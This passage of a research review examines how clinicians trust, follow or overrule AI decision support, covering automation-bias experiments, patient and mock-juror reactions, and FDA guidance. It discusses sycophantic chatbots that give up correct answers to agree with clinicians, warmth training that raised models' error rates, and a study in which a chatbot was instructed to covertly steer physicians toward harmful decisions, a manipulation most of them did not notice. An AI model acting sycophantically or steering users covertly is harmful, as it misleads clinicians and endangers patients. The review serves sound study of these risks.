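Later work on clinical decisions fits the pattern but does not replicate the experiment. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) concerns decisions such as the triage of critical casualties, where experts disagree and there may be no single right answer. It links similarity between how a person and a system make decisions to the person's trust in the system and willingness to delegate to it. *Influences on trust in the use of AI-based triage*, a Swedish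 interview study of primary care staff and patients, identified alignment with clinical expertise as one of three influences on trust.

A system can agree with a clinician without being sycophantic, so testing whether candour reduces trust requires comparing a system that gives way when a clinician disagrees with one that doesn't. No trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to a sycophantic or a candid version of the same model, so the claim that they would trust the candid version less rests on studies of the public and on studies of mock systems whose advice happened to match or contradict the clinician's.

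Clinicians may also react to AI differently from the public. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* compared dermatologists with members of the public who had identified the period of works of art in an earlier experiment. The dermatologists trusted the AI less and stuck to their own decisions more, but the tasks were too different to show whether expertise was the cause. People who start with little trust in a system and expect to overrule it might not react to disagreement as Cheng and colleagues' participants did.

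### Whether trust leads to use

Clinicians who trust AI more tend to accept more of its advice. This is one of the most robust findings in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review. In *Intricacies of human–AI interaction in dynamic decision-making for precision oncology*, clinicians who trusted a recommendation more tended to make final decisions closer to it, with rank correlations of 0.59 for lung cancer and 0.70 for liver cancer, where 1 is a perfect match.

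This kind of correlation could arise because clinicians followed the recommendations they trusted, or because they trusted the recommendations that resembled what they already meant to do. The correlation for lung cancer rose to 0.69 when the researchers left out clinicians who had not changed their decisions at all, so those clinicians can't account for all of it. But clinicians who changed their plans only slightly may still have trusted the system because it nearly agreed with them.

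Other results show that trust and reliance can be only loosely connected. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study in which most participants were nurses, clinicians trusted incorrect recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) asked physicians which model's reasoning they preferred and which model's answer they would be most willing to rely on. They preferred the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 in 265 cases but ranked its answer first in only 57.7% of those cases.

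Accepting a system's advice is also different from continuing to use it. If the argument is right, clinicians will abandon a candid system over weeks or months, but none of these studies measured that. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return but did not observe whether they did. Naveed and Fain counted the messages in each discussion and found no significant difference between the candid version (3.57 exchanges on average) and the ordinary one (3.38). That is weak evidence that candour doesn't drive people away, because the participants were paid to take part.

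Clinicians don't always choose their system. If a hospital builds one chatbot into its records software, a doctor who finds it disagreeable may keep using it because it is there. Users' preference for agreeable systems matters more for tools that doctors pick themselves, such as ChatGPT, and for companies that judge their models by users' ratings. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and keep using a product.

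### Whether warmth and candour can be separated

If people object to the tone of a contradiction more than to its content, a developer could keep their trust by making an honest model friendlier. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) show the risk of this in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 real conversations in warmer language while preserving their meaning and accuracy. Then they trained five 2024 models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version.

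On average, the warm models' error rate was 8.6 percentage points higher than the original models' on medical exam questions and 7.4 points higher across all four question sets. These averages are for plain questions, and the paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user stated a wrong belief, the gap was 11 points. Much of the increase in errors therefore did not depend on the user's opinion, though sycophancy added to it. The gap was widest, at 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness, which clinicians seldom do when they ask about a patient.

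Any additional training can harm a model, so the researchers also trained three of the models on replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. These cold models had error rates ranging from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth itself caused the harm. The warm models did about as well as the originals on most tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a hospital that relied on standard benchmarks could miss the problem.

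Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the link. People often soften or withhold unpleasant truths to be kind, so a model that learns from human writing may learn warmth and evasion together. Human raters may also have rewarded warmth over correctness during the models' earlier training. Neither explanation makes the combination inevitable, and the researchers propose training on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though they did not test this. Instructing a model to be warm usually did less harm than retraining it to be, but it still lowered two models' scores by as much as 12 and 14 points when the user held a wrong belief.

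A reply can be both warm and candid. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote critical replies in a friendly, human-like style. The friendly style did not change how strongly sycophancy affected participants' belief that they were in the right, but it reduced the extra trust in the model's integrity that sycophancy produced. This resembles Sun and Wang's finding that agreement looks less sincere when it comes with praise.

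Sun and Wang's results also suggest that warmth can make up for a lack of agreement. Participants rated the chatbot that praised them but presented both sides about as authentic (4.03) as the neutral one that agreed with them (4.09). Thirteen participants said they liked it when a chatbot acknowledged their view while offering others. However, presenting the pros and cons of self-driving cars is much gentler than telling a doctor that a diagnosis is wrong. Participants also barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the praising chatbots 4.97 for being complimentary and the neutral ones 4.81.

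Naveed and Fain instructed their candid version to be respectful, but participants rated it less respectful than any other version. The researchers could not tell whether participants disliked its manner or its disagreement. An experiment could settle this by showing clinicians the same correct contradiction and the same wrong agreement, each in a warm and a neutral tone.

### Why a clinician might prefer a critic

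A professional may value a critic because a second opinion is meant to provide criticism. Sivaraman and colleagues found that intensive-care physicians valued information from an AI system when it added to what they already knew. They also cite earlier studies in which experts complained that decision tools made more work for them by flagging problems they had already noticed. A chatbot that always agreed might plausibly come to seem useless because it also added nothing new, but this is untested.

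For that to happen, clinicians have to notice the agreement. A chatbot that abandons its diagnosis with "You're absolutely right" is easy to recognise as sycophantic. Content steering is much harder to notice, and Sun and Wang's results suggest that people find agreement most sincere when its tone is neutral.

A plausible contradiction might even raise trust. The kidney doctor who welcomed a system's unexpected emphasis on sodium is an example, but one interview can't show how common this is. The effect should be strongest when the clinician later learns who was right. In the example above, a single disagreement lowered the probability that the system was good from 50% to 40%. If the scan then shows that the system was right, the probability should rise to 60%. If the scan shows that it was wrong, the probability should fall to 20%. Both figures would be the same if the system had agreed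 with the clinician. Once the outcome is known, agreement adds no extra trust, and clinicians should trust the more accurate system more.

Real clinicians may not update their trust this evenly. Strong and colleagues describe studies in which trust collapsed after clinicians saw a system make errors, even though it was still performing within the expected range. An honest system that is sometimes wrong could lose trust this way too. A sycophantic one might be blamed less, though this appears to be untested, because a doctor who finds that both of them missed an embolism may see the mistake as their own.

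Doctors may also struggle to notice that a system is more accurate because it is candid. In *Do I Trust the AI?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), 37 physicians rated analyses of clinical cases by language models and by other physicians. They thought models with higher benchmark scores were more capable, but each further gain in score improved their opinion by less. A doctor using two very good chatbots may hardly notice that one is a few points more accurate, but its disagreements are obvious every time. An honest system is therefore more likely to keep its users in emergency medicine, where a test often shows who was right the same day, than in fields where doctors rarely find out.

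## Why clinicians follow wrong advice

Clinicians who keep using an AI system will sometimes get wrong advice from it, and their trust in the system doesn't reliably predict how they respond. Some accept advice they doubt, and some become more confident without becoming more accurate. Researchers usually study this by planting errors in the advice, which lets them choose when the system is wrong.

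### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

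| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestion was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave more wrong ratings than right ones. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes a similar pattern for ear infections. On its measure of automation bias, values above 1 mean the tool misled clinicians. Medical students scored 1.4, and clinicians with at least 11 years of experience scored 0.9.

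The mammography experiment did not include readings without AI, as Diagnostic Imaging pointed out. The gap of up to 60 percentage points therefore combines the help radiologists got from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a University of Nottingham study, published in July 2026, in which ten readers judged 60 mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial tool that marks suspicious areas. The tool missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers alone, but only 39% with the tool.

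False alarms did not cause this harm. On 14 healthy mammograms that the tool had marked as suspicious, the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. Each mark came with a suspicion score, and a low score may have reassured readers about something they would have found suspicious on their own. In one published example, the tool's three marks had scores of 35%, 35% and 10%, and the number of readers who wrongly flagged the image fell from six to two.

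In this study, the harmful advice was a missing mark on the image. A chatbot that leaves embolism off its list of diagnoses also misleads by omission, but a doctor reading a list may react differently from a radiologist searching an image.

### Physicians trained to question AI

Qazi and colleagues tested the same weakness with a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial published in *NEJM AI*. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources.

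The researchers offered half of the physicians ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, they inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They assessed the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points. Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with the error-free recommendations and 76.1% with the flawed set.

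These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed set contained no error. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the 14-point gap in correct first choices would be about 29 points on the three cases with errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the others were unaffected, the gap on those three cases was about 41 points among participants who did consult it. This is a rough estimate, since a physician who noticed one error might also have started to reject correct advice.

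Like the mammography experiment, the trial compared wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice. Some of the physicians who gave a wrong diagnosis might have done so without ChatGPT. The results can't be used to separate them from the physicians who gave up a correct diagnosis because of ChatGPT's advice, the only group that clearly showed automation bias.

The trial also can't show whether the training helped. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion* that every participant had taken the course, so there was no untrained group for comparison. The training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice, but untrained physicians might have done worse. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later study by the same research team, found that warning cues improved physicians' scores.

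### Accepting advice despite doubts

Clinicians may follow wrong advice because they don't notice that it's wrong, or they may have doubts and accept it anyway. In the pilot study mentioned earlier, *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, 59 nurses and nine physicians each read 21 short cases with a diagnosis and recommendation written by a language model. They accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on trust, transparency and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings.

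Before learning which recommendations were wrong, participants rated their trust in the wrong ones 0.77 points lower than in the right ones. Yet they accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748), compared with 84% of the right ones (568 of 680). The researchers counted 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections; without those, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations.

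Wrong advice lowered participants' trust, but often not enough for them to reject it. The possible gap between trust and behaviour that the paper describes may therefore be smaller than it looks. In the paper's statistical model, a typical less experienced nurse with an easy case would give a right recommendation a trust score of about 4.8 and a wrong one about 4.0, which is the midpoint of the scale. Someone with such mixed feelings could easily go either way when the only choices are "accept" and "reject".

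Participants had good reason to be more suspicious. After each case, they found out whether the recommendation had been right, and they won or lost points accordingly. The system was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, so rejecting every recommendation would have been slightly better than accepting every one. Participants did better than either strategy, deciding correctly 66% of the time.

### Why dermatologists seemed to resist

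The 223 dermatologists in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* appear to have behaved very differently. Küper and colleagues asked them to judge whether 24 skin lesions were benign or malignant on a slider from 0 to 100. The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating on the same scale and could change their own. The researchers had told them the system was 80% accurate, and it was wrong on five of the 24 images.

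When the AI contradicted the dermatologists' correct first answer, they abandoned that answer in 82 of 569 cases (14%). They switched less often when the AI was right and they were wrong, changing to the right answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%). On average, they moved the slider about a tenth of the way towards the AI's position.

The contrast with the nurses depends heavily on how the two studies counted. The dermatologists' final answer was wrong in 625 (56%) of the 1,115 readings with wrong advice. In 543 of those 625, their answer was wrong before they saw the AI's. If the researchers had recorded only final answers, the dermatologists would have looked at least as easy to mislead as the nurses. The nurses never gave a diagnosis of their own, so nobody knows how many would have made the same mistake without the AI.

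Experiments that compare cases with right and wrong advice can mislead if one set of cases is harder. Küper and colleagues chose at random which images would come with wrong advice, but those images happened to be harder. Before seeing any advice, the dermatologists were right on 51% of them and 67% of the others. With advice, the figures were 44% and 70%, so more than half of the final gap existed before the AI had any influence. A similar difference in difficulty could explain part of the 60-point gap on mammograms, but hardly all of it.

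Other differences probably mattered too. The dermatologists were doing a familiar task in their own specialty and had to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. The nurses judged finished recommendations on diagnoses that doctors usually make, and did not have to come up with an alternative when they rejected one.

Trust explained only 5.8% of the variation in how far the dermatologists moved towards the AI's advice. Those who trusted the system more accepted more of its corrections but also abandoned more of their own correct answers, so trust did not make them better at telling whether the advice was right.

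### Choosing the best of three answers

*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* also reports high rates of misplaced trust, but its method makes those rates hard to interpret. Three physicians divided up 315 cases and ranked three answers to each by how willing they would be to adopt them. The answers came from GPT-4o, OpenAI's o3 without tools, and o3 with tools such as literature search and clinical calculators, a setup the paper calls agentic. The researchers counted an answer as trusted if a physician ranked it first.

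| | o3 with tools | o3 without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answers ranked first | 154 of 315 | 101 of 315 |
| Wrong answers ranked first | 23.9% (49) | 27.4% (67) |
| Right answers not ranked first | 4.6% (5) | 52.9% (37) |
| Wrong answers as a share of those ranked first | 32% | 66% |

The first two percentages are shares of all of a model's wrong answers, about 205 for o3 with tools and 245 without. The last row, calculated from the published counts, shows how often a physician who adopted a first-ranked answer would have been wrong. The two versions of o3 differ much more on that measure.

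Physicians had to rank one of the three answers first in every case and couldn't reject all three, even if all were wrong. Ranking at random would put a third of wrong answers first, so the physicians did better than chance with both versions. Similarly, if two models were both right, only one could come first, and the other's answer counted as distrusted. That probably explains many of the 37 right answers from o3 without tools that physicians supposedly distrusted. The study also measured only what physicians said they would adopt, and none of them made a decision about a patient.

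### Ignoring evidence against the system

In real care, clinicians can sometimes see from their patients' progress that an AI system is wrong. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would use this kind of evidence. In the first of two online experiments, 105 physicians decided whether to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and the other half as having low sensitivity. After each decision, the physician saw whether the patient recovered.

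Physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others, even though the labels were meaningless. In both groups, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Asked afterwards to rate the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, physicians gave it 69.5 for the first group and 51.0 for the second, when the correct answer was 50 for both.

In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, the drug did nothing, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. Physicians still gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the rest, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second. The first rating is close to the 70% recovery rate, so physicians may have judged the drug by how many treated patients recovered and overlooked how many untreated ones did.

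Following the labels also hid some of the evidence against them. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients labelled highly sensitive and 17 others. About 19 of the first group and 12 of the second recovered, so physicians saw more successes among the patients labelled highly sensitive even though the recovery rate was the same. In groups this small, recovery rates can easily differ by 15 points through chance, so a single physician could not have been sure that the labels were wrong. The physicians' mistake in the second experiment is harder to excuse, because they saw untreated patients recover just as often as treated ones.

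Here too, physicians in the first experiment who thought the classification more reliable did not follow it more closely. On average, they all rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the system, and physicians may have assumed that someone had. The physicians also had only a label to go on, whereas a doctor on a ward has a history, an examination and test results.

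### Confidence without accuracy

Clinicians may not feel less sure when an AI system misleads them, which would leave them without a useful warning. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a small study in which 21 clinicians and trainees each reviewed four children's records, two of them with a tool that highlights behaviour relevant to autism and suggests a diagnosis. Participants were right in 57% of decisions with the tool and 67% without it, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was higher with the tool (1.33 against 1.09).

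The paper's discussion calls the rise in confidence significant, but the p-value was 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The fall in accuracy could also easily have been due to chance. The study therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't.

Participants were about as confident when the tool was wrong (1.40) as when it was right (1.31). The tool gave wrong advice in only ten decisions. Trainees made four of these and got all four wrong, which the paper reports as 0% accuracy.

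One child's record accidentally included a sentence saying that the child had autism, but the tool suggested that the child did not. Only two of the six participants who saw that suggestion reached the right decision, compared with three of the six who read the record without the tool. The numbers are too small to show that the tool caused the difference.

*Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) provides much stronger evidence that physicians can fail to notice bad advice. In the study, 225 physicians from 42 countries made a series of decisions about patients in neurological intensive care with help from a chatbot. Each physician used the same model under two conditions without knowing it. The researchers had instructed the model to steer the physician towards harmful choices in one condition and towards correct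 choices in the other.

Physicians made harmful decisions at 49% of the targeted points with the harmful version of the chatbot and 2% with the other version. The share of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and experience did not clearly protect physicians. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it, so a hospital that relied on its doctors to report a faulty chatbot would have heard nothing from most of the doctors misled. Only two physicians reported suspecting systematic steering or manipulation.

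Ordinary chatbots aren't instructed to cause harm, so these rates don't predict how often doctors will make mistakes when using them. The study also compared two versions that pushed doctors in opposite directions, which makes the gap wider than it would be between a harmful chatbot and no chatbot.

### Why wrong advice persuades

The simplest explanation for why clinicians defer to chatbots is that chatbots write fluently. A language model can argue as fluently for a wrong diagnosis as for a right one, which NEJM Clinician calls a "fluency trap". Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which even physicians deferred strongly to a model's explanations when they read those explanations before forming their own view. In the ranking study, the most common reason for preferring the reasoning of o3 with tools was that it cited literature or guidelines (119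 of 265 cases). But radiologists followed bare BI-RADS categories, and the physicians in the Deusto experiments followed a simple label, so advice can mislead without fluent prose. Testing how much fluency adds would require giving clinicians the same wrong diagnosis in polished and in terse form.

Accepting a recommendation also saves effort. If that were the main reason clinicians follow wrong advice, they should follow it more often when they have less time. In the pilot with mostly nurses, half of the participants had 45 seconds per case and the others had no limit, but the two groups accepted almost the same share of wrong recommendations (50.5% with the limit and 49.5% without). This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the groups saw different cases and time ran out in only 7% of decisions.

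How hard advice is to check may matter more than the general wish to save effort. Sánchez points out that a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as diagnosing the patient. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites earlier evidence that people defer more as advice becomes harder to verify. The Nottingham results fit this account, since readers could inspect a false alarm directly but would have had to search the whole image to find a cancer the tool had missed. The Deusto results fit less well because the evidence appeared on the screen after every decision, though physicians would have had to keep a tally to use it.

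A good record can also make people less careful. The radiologists in the 2023 experiment saw ten correct suggestions before the first wrong one, so it was reasonable for them to trust the system. In the pilot, participants who trusted one recommendation more also tended to trust the next one more. But when the first wrong recommendation followed four correct ones, 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it, fewer than the average for wrong recommendations. Past success may strengthen deference, but it isn't necessary, since the physicians in the Deusto experiments followed a system whose record they knew nothing about.

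Some of this deference has little to do with AI. Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI system or a human expert. In an earlier study, Vinas and colleagues found that members of the public responded the same way to false labels that were not presented as the work of AI. Both results suggest that people often accept advice they can't easily check, whatever its source.

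### Whether planted errors exaggerate the danger

Most of these experiments contained far more errors than a hospital would tolerate in a system it used every day:

| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Result when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* | 21% | Dermatologists abandoned 14% of correct first answers |
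| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | 55% to 80% of ratings were wrong, depending on experience |
| Nottingham study, reported by AuntMinnie | 47% | Detection of missed cancers fell from 71% to 39% |
| Qazi and colleagues | 50% | Correct first choices fell by about 29 points (estimate) |
| *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* | 52% | Participants accepted 50% of wrong recommendations |

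A high error rate exaggerates the total harm but not necessarily the harm from each error. The dermatology data allow a rough separation of the two. Wrong advice led to a net loss of 7.1 correct answers per 100 readings in which dermatologists received it, and right advice led to a net gain of 3.1 per 100. If those rates stayed the same, the system would do more good than harm as long as it was wrong in less than about 31% of cases. At an error rate of 5%, right advice would add about 30 correct answers per 1,000 readings and wrong advice would remove about four.

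Clinicians may stop checking advice if they see an error once a month rather than every few cases, so experiments with many errors could underestimate how often clinicians follow each one. Error rates in practice can still be high when the questions are hard. In the ranking study, o3 with tools was wrong in about 205 of 315 cases with no planted errors, although the researchers had picked cases that required interpreting medical images.

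Planted errors also reach different clinicians than sycophantic errors do. Researchers choose which cases get wrong advice without knowing what each clinician believes, whereas a sycophantic model gives wrong advice mainly to clinicians who are already wrong. When the dermatologists' first answer was wrong, they corrected it in 10% of cases if the AI's advice was right and in three of 546 if the advice was also wrong. A sycophantic system would have prevented few corrections among these dermatologists, because they rarely corrected themselves even when the advice was right. It would prevent far more among clinicians like the doctors in the ear study, who accepted about 85% of the classifier's correct contradictions.

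## What clinicians risk when they overrule or follow the system

A clinician who disagrees with an AI system also has to consider how others will judge the decision. If the system's answer is in the patient's record, the patient may read it the same day and a lawyer may read it years later. Either possibility can pressure the clinician to follow advice that seems wrong.

### How patients react to a disagreement

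Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, asked 1,606 US adults to imagine having a CT scan to screen for lung cancer. In three of the four versions of the results, the radiologist found a 7 mm nodule with a 1–2% risk of cancer and recommended another scan in six months. The radiologist worked alone in the first version, and an AI system agreed in the second. In the third, the AI measured the nodule at 9 mm, put the risk at 5–15% and recommended more imaging immediately. The fourth version swapped the radiologist's and the AI's findings and recommendations.

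| | Radiologist alone | AI agrees | Radiologist recommends less than AI | Radiologist recommends more than AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the radiologist's advice (1–6) | 4.57 | 4.55 | 4.01 | 4.63 |
| Would recommend the radiologist (1–10) | 7.24 | 7.40 | 6.47 | 7.43 |
| Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | 7.45 | 7.55 | 6.82 | 7.58 |
| Chose the radiologist's plan | 63% | 63% | 48% | 64% |

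The radiologist gave identical advice in the first three columns, so the differences between them come from the AI's result. A more worrying AI result lowered agreement with the radiologist by about half a point and led about 15% of participants to choose a different plan, while a supporting result did not raise agreement. The reaction isn't unreasonable, since these participants had heard a second estimate of their cancer risk that was several times higher, and nobody had told them how accurate the AI or the radiologist was.

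Participants' agreement with the radiologist varied with how much medical care they generally wanted. The 40% or so who wanted as much as possible agreed especially strongly with a radiologist who recommended more care than the AI did. The 19% who preferred to avoid care agreed less with that radiologist, but they didn't give significantly more support to one who recommended less care than the AI. Real patients may react differently, particularly to a doctor they know, because people seldom choose or meet their radiologist.

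*AI disagreement may shake patient trust in doctors* (Tutella, 2026) describes a Penn State experiment in which 135 US adults had a short online therapy session with "Dr. Alex", a chatbot playing a human doctor. Dr. Alex recommended cognitive behavioural therapy and offered a second opinion from an AI assistant, which either agreed or disagreed. Agreement made the recommendation seem more credible, while disagreement made participants see more medical uncertainty and think the doctor was lazier. Both effects appeared only among people who found Dr. Alex human-like, and disagreement raised uncertainty most among those who believed machines are more accurate than people.

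The researchers advise doctors to explain why the system's recommendation might differ from their own, for example because its data came mostly from white Western patients. They also suggest a softer approach, saying that a tool has highlighted some points worth exploring. This may preserve trust, but a patient who hears only this may not realise the system recommended something else. Madanay and colleagues write that presenting both recommendations can burden patients with choosing between a doctor and a machine, while presenting only one can be paternalistic if both are reasonable.

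### How mock jurors judge a missed diagnosis

Malpractice cases take years and most end in private settlements, so researchers study liability by asking members of the public to judge hypothetical lawsuits. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 participants considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed a chest abnormality. One version of each case involved no AI. In the others, an AI system had either found what the radiologist missed or missed it too, and some participants also learned the system's error rates.

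In the brain-bleed case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when no AI was used. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. When participants learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third in the case where both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suggests that people tend to assume AI is always right, and that once they learn it isn't, they become more sympathetic to radiologists who contradict it.

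Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, from the same research group, then tested whether the radiologist's procedure matters. In it, 282 mock jurors judged the brain-bleed case, this time always with an AI system that had flagged the scan. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care if they had read the scan only once, after the AI's warning. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had read it both before and after the warning.

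Both radiologists missed the same bleed despite the same warning, so the jurors apparently gave credit for the extra reading. The researchers did not investigate why. The 53% is close to the 56% for a radiologist without AI in the earlier experiment, which suggests a second reading removes most of the penalty for contradicting the system. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different participants.

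### Who is blamed for a harmful treatment

Many treatment decisions, unlike the diagnosis of a bleed, have no single right answer. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) told US adults about a woman with ovarian cancer whose physician consulted an AI system about her chemotherapy. Depending on the version, the system recommended the standard dose or one five times as high, and the physician either followed the recommendation or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

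In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with members of the public in the US and Germany. They added 248 German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US malpractice cases often go before lay juries. The table groups the ratings by the dose the patient received.

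| Dose given | AI's advice | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | High | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| High | High | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| High | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The later paper prints the physicians' 6.07 as "60.07", an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

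Every group gave its lowest rating to the physician who chose the high dose against the AI's advice. Physicians who gave the standard dose against unusual advice were rated about as well as those who followed it, at least in the later experiment. The pressure to follow an AI is therefore strongest when its advice is conventional. A doctor with a good reason to depart from a guideline, such as a patient's unusual history, may now have to justify contradicting both the guideline and the AI.

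Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier findings, but the AI had much less influence on the US public in the replication. Its support raised the rating of either dose by 1.22 points in 2020 and by 0.42 in 2023. People may have become less impressed by AI as it became familiar. The samples may also have differed, since the researchers excluded about a third of participants in 2020 and nearly half of the Americans in 2023, mostly for failing checks or not finishing.

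### How liability could encourage clinicians to give in

These experiments all begin with a harmed patient, so jurors never hear about the times when a clinician was right to overrule the system. In the earlier mammography example, consultants who overruled a warning in routine screening would be right about 98% of the time, but only the other 2% could lead to a lawsuit over a missed cancer. Following a false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary test and some anxiety for the patient, which is less likely to end in court.

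Fear of being sued could change a radiologist's decision. Suppose that missing a bleed does 50 times as much harm as an unnecessary follow-up scan. A radiologist who considers only the patient should order the scan if the AI's warning has more than a 2% chance of being right (1 ÷ 50). If the radiologist also fears being sued for ignoring the warning, and gives that as much weight as the harm to the patient, a miss counts as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary scan and the threshold falls to 1%. The radiologist would then order a scan after a warning with a 1.5% chance of being right, even though the scan would, on average, do the patient more harm than good.

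Grayson Baird, who worked on the two radiology experiments, argues that such incentives already discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, and that patients receive unnecessary follow-up care as a result. Madanay and colleagues similarly suggest that clinicians may agree with AI or recommend extra tests to avoid upsetting patients or being sued. Both claims are plausible, but the experiments measured the opinions of patients and jurors and did not observe whether clinicians changed their decisions. The mock jurors also judged alone, without the competing expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

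Liability could also make sycophantic systems more attractive. In the brain-bleed case, the share of jurors who sided with the radiologist was about 25 percentage points higher when the AI had made the same mistake than when it had caught it. A doctor worried about lawsuits would have a reason to prefer a chatbot that agrees, or to mention a diagnosis before asking for its opinion. Jurors might be less forgiving if they saw a transcript in which the doctor had suggested the answer, but the experiments did not test this.

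### What US and EU rules require

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as medical devices. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software the law exempts. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, is final guidance but isn't legally binding. Image classifiers can't qualify for the exemption because they analyse medical images. Other software may qualify if it supports a clinician's judgement without replacing or directing it, and if the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

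FDA's account of automation bias, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the system gave no prompt. FDA considers the bias worse in emergencies, when clinicians have little time to consider other information, so software intended for time-critical decisions doesn't qualify for the exemption. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not made clear which decisions count as time-critical. A chatbot sold for diagnosing sudden breathlessness in emergency departments would probably not be exempt.

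FDA also recommends that exempt software identify the medical information it used. If a chatbot had to list the doctor's suspected diagnosis among its inputs, the doctor could see that its answer was not independent. The guidance doesn't require this, and its examples of inputs are mostly facts about the patient, such as diagnoses and test results.

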